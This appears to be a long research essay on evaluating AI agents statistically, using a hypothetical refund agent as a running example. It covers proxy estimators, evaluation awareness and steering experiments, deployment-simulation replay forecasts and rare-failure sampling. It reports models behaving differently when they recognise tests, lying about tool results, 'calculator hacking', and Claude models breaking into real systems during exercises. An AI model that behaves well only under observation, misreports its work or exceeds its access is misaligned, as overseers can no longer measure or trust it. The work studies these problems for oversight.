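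Let $\tilde\ell_j$ be the guessed result in case $j$ and $\ell_j$ the true one, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator picks case $i$ with probability $q_i$ out of $N$ cases and checks it. The first estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat S=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac{\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i}{Nq_i}.$$

The first term is the average guess, and the second corrects it using the error in the guess for the checked case. Dividing by $q_i$ gives less weight to cases that the evaluator was more likely to pick. The estimate, averaged over all possible picks, equals the true failure rate in the pool, however bad the guesses are. In later rounds, the true results replace the guesses for the cases already checked.

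The method favours cases where the guess is likely to be wrong, and it stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. This stopping rule can make an ordinary interval misleading, because the evaluator is more likely to stop when the interval looks narrow by chance. In a synthetic test, a rival method's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time. *CELEUS* uses intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops, and these missed the true value 2.1% of the time.

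The main experiments used six pairs of models, such as Llama-3-8B as a proxy for Llama-3-70B. The table gives the median number of checks needed for an interval 5 percentage points wide.

| Benchmark | Cases in the pool | Standard method | *CELEUS* without small models | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
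| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54 to 62% fewer checks than the standard one, but much of that saving didn't require a small model. Adding both the small models and the rule for picking cases saved 18 to 37%.

A poor small model makes the method slower but doesn't make the interval wrong, which is an advantage over using a proxy's score directly. The large model still has to answer every question in the pool, so the method reduces only the checking that people do. The interval also accounts for the pool being only a sample of possible cases, so with the paper's settings, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 cases can never give an interval 5 points wide, even if people check all of them. An interval of that width is still too wide for a retailer that needs to tell a 2% rate of wrongful refunds from a 1% rate. The guarantee also doesn't cover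 real customers whose requests differ from those in the pool, a problem that *CELEUS* leaves to future work.

### A predictor outside its training data

A predictor used without such corrections can fail when the cases change. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 simulated agents on a circle without telling them to gather in one place. At each step, a language model read a description of where the others were and moved its agent forward or back, or left it in place. The description was either a short numerical summary or one of two histograms listing the share of agents in each part of the circle.

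Whether the agents lined up depended on both the model and the description. At the stronger of two settings for how far each move carried an agent, GPT-5.4-mini's agents lined up in all six runs with the numerical summary and in none with either histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents lined up in every run with either histogram and in none with the numerical summary. Using one model as a proxy for the other would therefore have given the wrong result for every description.

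One run takes 1,700 calls to the language model, so Ezaki and colleagues tried to replace GPT-5.4-mini with statistical predictors, one for each description. They trained these mostly on artificial arrangements of agents, and all three passed a test on artificial arrangements that were not in the training data. The test left open whether the training data covered the arrangements that arise when agents react to one another.

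Neither histogram predictor reliably gave adequate coverage on new arrangements. With one of them, only 5.3% of 1,430 new arrangements had adequate coverage. Checking how similar these arrangements were to the training data would not have revealed the problem, because each one exactly matched a training case in the features the predictor used. But for 64.4% of them, the language model had responded inconsistently to the most similar training cases. Ezaki and colleagues stopped work on both predictors before using them in a simulation.

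The third predictor, for the numerical summary, had a more specific fault in that it overestimated how often GPT-5.4-mini would leave its agent in place. In 30 arrangements from real runs, GPT-5.4-mini always moved its agent, but the predictor gave it an average 13.2% chance of staying put. GPT-5.4-mini did mostly stay put when the other agents formed two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, but it moved when there was an excess of just 2% on one side. The predictor apparently also expected it to stay put in arrangements that were only roughly balanced.

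A revised version separated the two situations and reduced the 13.2% to 3.3%. Ezaki and colleagues then froze this version and compared it with 44 new runs of the language model. Its average error in predicting how often agents stayed put fell by 6.1 percentage points. Its error in predicting the final alignment, which is measured from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.013, and some results did not improve.

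The same could happen to a retailer that trained a predictor on single customer messages. Once the predicted replies start to steer the conversation, customers will write messages the training data did not contain. The retailer would need to test the predictor on whole conversations, including some that the real agent produced.

### Interpretable copies

Some researchers study an AI system through a replacement model. They train this simpler network to reproduce the system's internal activity with parts that people can interpret, then search it for the mechanism behind a behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can give the same answers through different internal mechanisms, so the replacement may have extra mechanisms or be missing some of the original's.

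Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers search the copy for a mechanism that deceives users and find none, this shows only that they did not find one in the copy. The problem is worse when the deception is rare. A copy that gives the same reply as the original in 99.9% of cases could lack the deception entirely if the original deceives users in one reply out of 10,000.

Barez and colleagues suggest testing copies with interchange interventions. For the refund agent, researchers could run the copy on two requests, one made before the return deadline and one after it, and move the internal activity that seems to represent the deadline from the second run into the first. They would then do the same with the corresponding activity in the original. If only the copy changes its decision, it has the wrong mechanism. If both change, the copy has passed for that mechanism and those requests.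 Researchers can only test mechanisms they have found, so the test cannot show that the copy includes everything in the original.

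## Tests that models recognise, and replay of real use as an alternative

Testing the original system instead of a copy can still give a misleading result, because the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The resulting error depends on the system being tested as well as on the simulator, so the same simulated shop may give a nearly correct failure rate for one system and a rate that is much too low for another.

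Suppose an agent grants wrongful refunds at a rate $f_1$ when it takes a conversation for a test and at a rate $f_0$ when it does not. It takes a share $w$ of the simulated conversations for tests, and a share $v$ of the real ones. If nothing else differs, the bias is

$$q-p=(w-v)(f_1-f_0).$$

Two agents with $f_0=2\%$, $f_1=0.5\%$ and $v=5\%$ would both wrongly refund about 1.9% of real customers. The first recognises 60% of the simulated conversations as tests and wrongly refunds 1.1% of simulated customers. The second recognises 17% and wrongly refunds 1.7%. A retailer comparing these results would choose the first agent, even though the two differ only in how often they recognise tests.

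Neo Research put several models through the same fictional scenarios. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. This measure combines recognising the test with changing the response, though a model can do either without the other.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

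Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The tests included coding tasks, contest mathematics and scenarios designed to reveal scheming. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9 to 100% of the runs from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the mislabelled conversations came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

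A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about being tested during the test itself, so a separate monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning from the original runs. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating its alignment in 1.2% of runs in one group of tests for deception and cheating and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of test recognition in the internal activity of six open models. They used a linear probe, which measures how far a model's activity points in a chosen direction. They found the direction by comparing activity across 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe rated a random test question as more test-like than a random real chat more than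 70% of the time. But a language model used as a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written answers.

The strength of the internal signal on a prompt also barely predicted whether the model mentioned a test. The Spearman correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 in every model, about as low as for a random direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the two are unrelated, because the models so rarely mentioned tests. Even a perfect match would have given a correlation of only about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often (in 6.1% of its answers) and about 0.07 for the model that mentioned them least (0.17%).

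A model can also recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to Python code more often in test-like settings than in ordinary ones. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0% more often in the test-like settings, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model 65.3% more often. An evaluator therefore can't rule out such a habit by searching the reasoning for the word "test", though the result doesn't show how common such habits are, because the researchers planted this one.

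*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only weak links in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, but it studied the change in behaviour in depth in just one model.

### Reducing awareness to see what changes

Researchers can change how aware a model is of being tested by steering it, which means adding a direction to its internal activity, or removing one, while it writes. If the model behaves worse when it is less aware of the test, the original result probably overstated how well it behaves.

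Anthropic has tried this on several Claude models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against internal features for fake or suspicious content made it mention tests much less and misbehave more. The effect on Claude Opus 4.6 was smaller. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), but limited effects on its other tests.

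Claude Mythos Preview also cooperated more with misuse when steered, according to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*. It still misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison was hard on Mythos Preview because the older models kept any advantage their own awareness gave them. Awareness may therefore have improved Mythos Preview's score without explaining its lead over the older models.

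Greater awareness of being tested can make a model more cautious or less. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that refused a harmful request, then complied when steering made it less aware of the test. In another example, a model that had refused complied after steering made it more aware.

The effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing how well it followed instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. The refund agent might grant a doubtful refund if it thinks the retailer is testing how helpful it is, and refuse the same refund if it suspects a trap. So $f_1-f_0$ can be positive or negative.

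Steering also has a problem as an experiment, because the direction that researchers remove may contain more than awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model:

1. They collected reasoning in which the model said that it was in a test, and compared the activity of each neuron in those sentences with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning.
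2. They selected the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences and held each one at its average level from the other sentences.
3. They ran the model again and counted its mentions of a test and its refusals of harmful requests.

Mentions of a test fell from 12.6–51.8% of runs to at most 1.4% across QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3. QwQ-32B also refused less often. This may not mean that it had refused because it recognised the test, since refusals fell even in runs where it had never mentioned one. Feng and colleagues estimate that the written mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the decrease in refusals.

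They then repeated the intervention but left intact the part of the neurons' output along the model's refusal direction. Mentions of a test stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusals came back. Much of the original drop in refusals therefore came from interfering with refusal directly. The rest may reflect awareness that the model did not put into words, or some other overlap.

Anthropic raises the possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse partly by noticing that a request is artificial. Suppressing that awareness would then weaken a defence that also works in real use, and the steered model would look worse than the released one. A steered test can therefore overstate the rate of bad behaviour in real use, whereas an ordinary test can understate it, so evaluators can't take the steered result as the real rate.

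Evaluators also have to measure test awareness again for each new version of a model. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo 3 mentioned tests about equally often after its first two stages of further training, but substantially more often after reinforcement learning. Bharadwaj describes work by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which newer open models mentioned tests more often, which raised their measured safety.

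More realistic tests would avoid the need for steering, provided evaluators know which details matter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. The retailer would then gain little from giving simulated customers convincing names and addresses if those customers ask for things no real customer wants.

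Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and the models mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise.

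### Replaying recorded conversations

Real conversations contain none of the signs that come from inventing a test. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced deployment simulation, which replays recorded conversations and lets an unreleased model write the next response. Williams and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. They take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
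2. The new model writes the next response, in surroundings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The team adds any important new kind to its list and fixes a grader for every kind, in the form of written instructions to a language model. The share of responses that a grader flags is the forecast for that misbehaviour.
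5. After release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model. The team checks whether it missed any kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

The retailer could do the same with its old refund agent's conversations and count the wrongful refunds in the new agent's replies. The count works as a forecast only if the retailer samples the conversations at random. Choosing the most difficult ones would teach it more about the agent's weaknesses, but not how often they appear in ordinary use.

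Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, help with violent crime, and lies about a tool's results. GPT-5 graded all the responses.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, but not all of them preceded the launch. For the earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team calculated the forecasts afterwards.

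### How good the forecasts were

Across all three models, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale, as mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

A developer also wants to know whether a new model will be worse than the last. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. Among behaviours that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

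The detailed results are somewhat less impressive. Deployment simulation was right and the older tests wrong in five of the 13 cases, and the reverse never happened. A split of five to none would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the methods were equally good. In three of the five cases, all about extremist content, the older tests produced a tie, and so no prediction, because no model had failed any of the prompts. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as errors. On the 14 behaviours that changed by a factor of less than 1.5, deployment simulation was right eight times and the older tests nine times.

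OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most. But a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change a lot, so it can't use only the forecasts that are likely to be good.

The main registered hypothesis was that deployment simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. To test it, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $\hat p$ by how probable it made the measured result of $K$ incidents in $N$ responses:

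$$-\frac{K\ln \hat p+(N-K)\ln(1-\hat p)}{N}.$$

Deployment simulation had the lower (better) score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly higher, so the test did not support the hypothesis. The table shows some of the forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
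| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and OpenAI would have known from it that the problem was about to triple. In the last three rows, the behaviour was forecast to become less common but became more common. The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, the disguised use of the browser as a calculator.

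The average score depends heavily on common behaviours, because errors there affect more incidents. Deployment simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been left out, so the result is weak evidence about the method as a whole. For release decisions, it is more worrying that five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, while none were too high by that much.

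In the remaining registered comparison, deployment simulation gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours. Such an advantage had a 4.7% probability of arising by chance, but Williams and colleagues had corrected an error in the older tests' estimates after seeing the results, and they do not treat the finding as confirmed.

The audit's one success was in a retrospective test on a single, fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and replaying GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before release. Williams and colleagues found no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so nobody yet knows how many such behaviours the audit would miss.

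### Where the forecast error came from

A replay differs from real use because its conversations come from users of the old model and because the new model answers them in an imitation of the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by repeating the replay of GPT-5.4 after its release, this time on conversations from its own users.

Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate of a misbehaviour when model $X$ continues conversations recorded with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ the rate when $X$ is in real use. Then

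$$\ln\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\ln\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}+\ln\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}.$$

The left side is the whole forecast error. The first term on the right is the conversation-sample error, since only the source of the conversations changes. The second is the environment error, since the conversations come from the right users and only the environment differs. The two errors can cancel. If using old conversations halves the rate of wrongful refunds and an unrealistic refund tool doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck.

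For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. OpenAI considers the result good news because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what future users will ask.

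This split requires conversations with the new model, which exist only after release. Before release, the retailer could have its old agent continue conversations recorded from that agent's own use. If the old agent grants twice as many wrongful refunds in the replay as it did with the same customers in reality, the replay environment is causing the extra refunds. The environment might affect the new agent differently, but the retailer would know not to trust the forecast yet.

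The sampling period matters too. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model than it changed between successive models. Williams and colleagues had sampled from long periods and now think that the most recent conversations may be better. They add that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt during those periods, so changes in what users asked may not explain all the variation.

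### Whether a model recognises the replay

Williams and colleagues also gave replayed conversations to the detector that had identified nearly all traditional tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work, occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76.0% of traditional test runs, depending on the group of tests. On every measure of awareness, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

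In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue from replies in an older model's style, which could let it recognise the replay. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 after release.

According to these figures, the replay looks much like real use to the model. But the model can still behave differently in the two, as the 21-fold error on calculator hacking shows.

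### Replaying work that involves tools

A recorded chat contains everything the model needs to write its next reply, but a recorded coding session does not, because the new model may open a file that the old one never touched or run a different command. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model play the tools, as in the simulated software of earlier tests, but supplied it with much more material. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to:

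- the original session, so that it could return the recorded result when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it had been at that moment, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of calls and replies from other sessions
- network services that it could read but not change.

The simulator could also use the original session to reproduce failures such as a broken connection. These matter because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

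The improvement in the discriminator test came from this material. The judge, GPT-5.4, mistook the simulated ending of a session for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the material and in 49.5% with all of it. Each kind of material also improved the result on its own. But GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so as the judge it may have missed errors in its own simulation.

Comparing rates avoids this problem. When GPT-5.4 continued its own Codex sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misalignment were close to those in the real sessions ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). The simulation may be less accurate for a model that works very differently from its predecessor, because few tool calls in the original session will match the new model's.

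OpenAI has since used the method on its newest flagship model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's system card for Astra states that the model is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that its intentions are harder to detect. Astra might therefore have received fewer flags partly because the graders missed some of its misbehaviour.

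### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could serve as a substitute. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Three GPT-5-series models each wrote a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations.

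The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing, but a developer relying on it would choose the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within about 11-fold of the real rate, which is enough to tell a very common failure from a very rare one. Errors were far larger for six behaviours involving tool use, such as promising to continue a task in the background. The collection includes little of this kind of work, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations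 have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment behaviours from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The forecast for concealed uncertainty worsened most, as expected, since a grader who can't read a model's reasoning can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

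Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. They suggest that WildChat may measure a general tendency that also affects behaviour in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that the judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured its own company's models. A check against real use was possible only for OpenAI's models, so nobody knows how well WildChat predicts the behaviour of the others.

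### What a replay can't tell the retailer

The recorded customer never reacts to the new response, so the retailer can't see whether the new agent would give in if the customer insisted. Some recorded customers do insist, but they were arguing with the old agent. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That finding may hold for ordinary chat but not for refunds, where a customer who hears "no" has a reason to try again.

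The rate is also per response, whereas the retailer wants to know how many conversations end in a wrongful refund. If the agent makes the error in 0.5% of its responses and each conversation has four responses, about 2% of conversations will contain an error, assuming the errors are independent. The share will be lower if a few persistent customers cause most of the errors.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. Suppose the retailer's grader misses half of all wrongful refunds. The measured rate will be half the true one in both the replay and real use, so the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports, but they often rely on the model's reasoning to reveal its intent. People would have to check a sample of real responses to find what the graders miss.

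All the evidence on accuracy comes from one company, which supplied the models, the conversations and the graders. The ChatGPT conversations exclude business customers, people who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and anyone who attached a file. The forecasts may be worse for those users.

Finally, people made the recorded requests to the old model. The GPT-5-series models were similar enough that this caused only moderate errors. But if the retailer's new agent is the first that can issue partial refunds or cancel subscriptions, hardly any old conversations will contain such requests, and replaying more of those conversations will not help much.

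## Situations the simulator leaves out, and rare failures

Requests that customers hardly ever made to the old agent are one of three kinds of situation that a test can miss:

- The simulator can't produce the situation. If the simulated payment system always answers at once, no run will contain a late answer.
- The simulator can produce the situation, but the test didn't happen to include it. Perhaps one simulated customer in 1,000 disputes a card charge, and the retailer ran only 200 conversations.
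- The situation arises only because people use the new system differently. Once customers learn that the agent can grant partial refunds, some may ask for one on every order.

Running more simulations can expose rare failures, but not failures in situations the simulator leaves out. OpenAI argues that simulating more conversations widens coverage, which therefore depends more on computing power than on the work of writing tests. That is true for requests like those in the recorded conversations. But OpenAI warns that past use may not match how people use a more capable model after a major product change, a new tool or a world event.

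Closing the first gap requires changing the simulator, and sometimes keeping a harmless real component is enough. In Nubank's simulation, Alcobaça and colleagues imitated the tools that change something, but tools that only read information, such as a search of the bank's help articles, could stay live. For the third gap, the retailer can guess what customers will ask for and add those requests to the test, but it can only check those guesses in real use.

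### How many runs a rare failure needs

If a simulated conversation ends in failure with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ independent conversations contain no failure is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ for which this chance is still 5% gives a 95% upper limit:

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A retailer that sees no wrongful refunds in 300 simulated conversations can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate of wrongful refunds in simulation is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 conversations with no wrongful refunds. If the retailer builds those 30,000 from only 100 written customer instructions, the conversations are not independent, and the true limit is higher. These limits apply only to the simulated rate, which may differ from the rate with real customers.

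OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A test of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30 million. To estimate the failure rate to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 384 failures, and so about 3.8 billion conversations.

OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviours rarer than that can still matter for a widely used model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model receives a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer means an average of one harmful answer per day.

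Very large tests also need a very accurate scorer. If the scorer wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000, a test of a million conversations will produce about ten false alarms and most likely no real cases of OpenAI's once-in-ten-million failure.

### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by including dangerous cases more often than they really occur, then correcting for this in the calculation. Suppose one real customer in 1,000 disputes the card charge while asking for a refund. The agent wrongly refunds 20% of these customers and nobody else, so the true rate of wrongful refunds is 0.02%. A test of 1,000 conversations in the real proportions would have an 82% chance of showing no wrongful refund at all. With importance sampling, the test goes like this:

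1. The retailer puts a disputed charge in half of the 1,000 simulated conversations.
2. It counts the wrongful refunds. About 100 of the 500 conversations with a disputed charge will end in one.
3. It gives each conversation a weight, which is the real share of its type divided by the share in the test. The weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a disputed charge and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for any other conversation.
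4. It adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of conversations. The result is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

The standard error is just under a tenth of the estimate. Sampling conversations in their real proportions would take about 555,000 conversations to reach the same precision.

In general, if $f(x)$ is the real frequency of situation $x$, $g(x)$ its frequency in the test, and $I(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

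$$\hat q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,I(x_i).$$

The estimate is correct on average because the test draws $x$ with frequency $g(x)$, which cancels the $g(x)$ in the weight. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) adds the condition that both distributions must cover the same situations. Weighting can't account for a situation that the test never draws, so the method does not help with the first gap. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied importance sampling to rare crashes during lane changes, because the number of ordinary simulated tests needed grows without limit as crashes become rarer.

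The weights are only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If two customers in 1,000 dispute a charge, instead of one, the true rate of wrongful refunds is 0.04%, but the calculation still gives 0.02%. The retailer can count disputed charges in its records, but it would need about 100,000 past conversations to estimate their share with a relative standard error of 10%. It can't estimate the frequency of a new type of request this way, because it has no records of such requests.

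Failures can also occur among the cases that the test makes less common. Suppose the agent also wrongly refunds one in 10,000 of the other customers, which raises the true rate to 0.03%. With only 500 such conversations, the test has a 95% chance of missing this problem, and the estimate will then be 0.02% with a misleadingly small error. If one of these failures does appear, its weight of 1.998 will raise the estimate to about 0.22%, roughly seven times the true rate. Importance sampling therefore works best when the evaluator already knows roughly where the failures are.

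### Rare answers to the same request

A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can also fail rarely when given the same request repeatedly. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, 74.0% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer.

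Some of those may be mistakes by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if the tested model never did anything wrong. The judge's error rate was probably lower, because only 17.9% of the requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, ever led to a flagged answer.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 answers each time. They steered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Here the evaluator doesn't have to guess any frequencies, because they can calculate the probability of a given answer under each model. But they need access to the model's weights, which a retailer that rents its model from another company usually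 lacks.

Estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. But the comparison can't confirm the lowest estimates. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer produces, on average, only one harmful answer in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests that produced none.

Rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to answer it. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but the chance rose to 19% for the most successful of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed to trick the model. A precise estimate for one wording therefore gives little idea of how a model will respond when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

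### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of requests to predict the worst one in a much larger set. They rely on the fact that a request can have a measurable chance of producing a bad answer even if it has not yet produced one. The method has four steps:

1. For each request in the small set, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
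2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi+b$, where $S$ is the share of requests that score at least $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to $S=1/n$ to predict the highest score among $n$ requests, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line implies that $-\ln p$ for the worst request shrinks by the same factor whenever $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the chance is 4.6% for the worst request in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

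Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Overall, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

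The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If that average and the 72% figure describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or about 3,000-fold.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In that test, forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed more than half of the time were correct in 75% of cases.

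Angell and colleagues suggest their own estimates as a better input for such forecasts. They report that forecasts from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests matched the results for the other 70%. This was an easy test because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split probably put differently worded versions of most questions in both sets.

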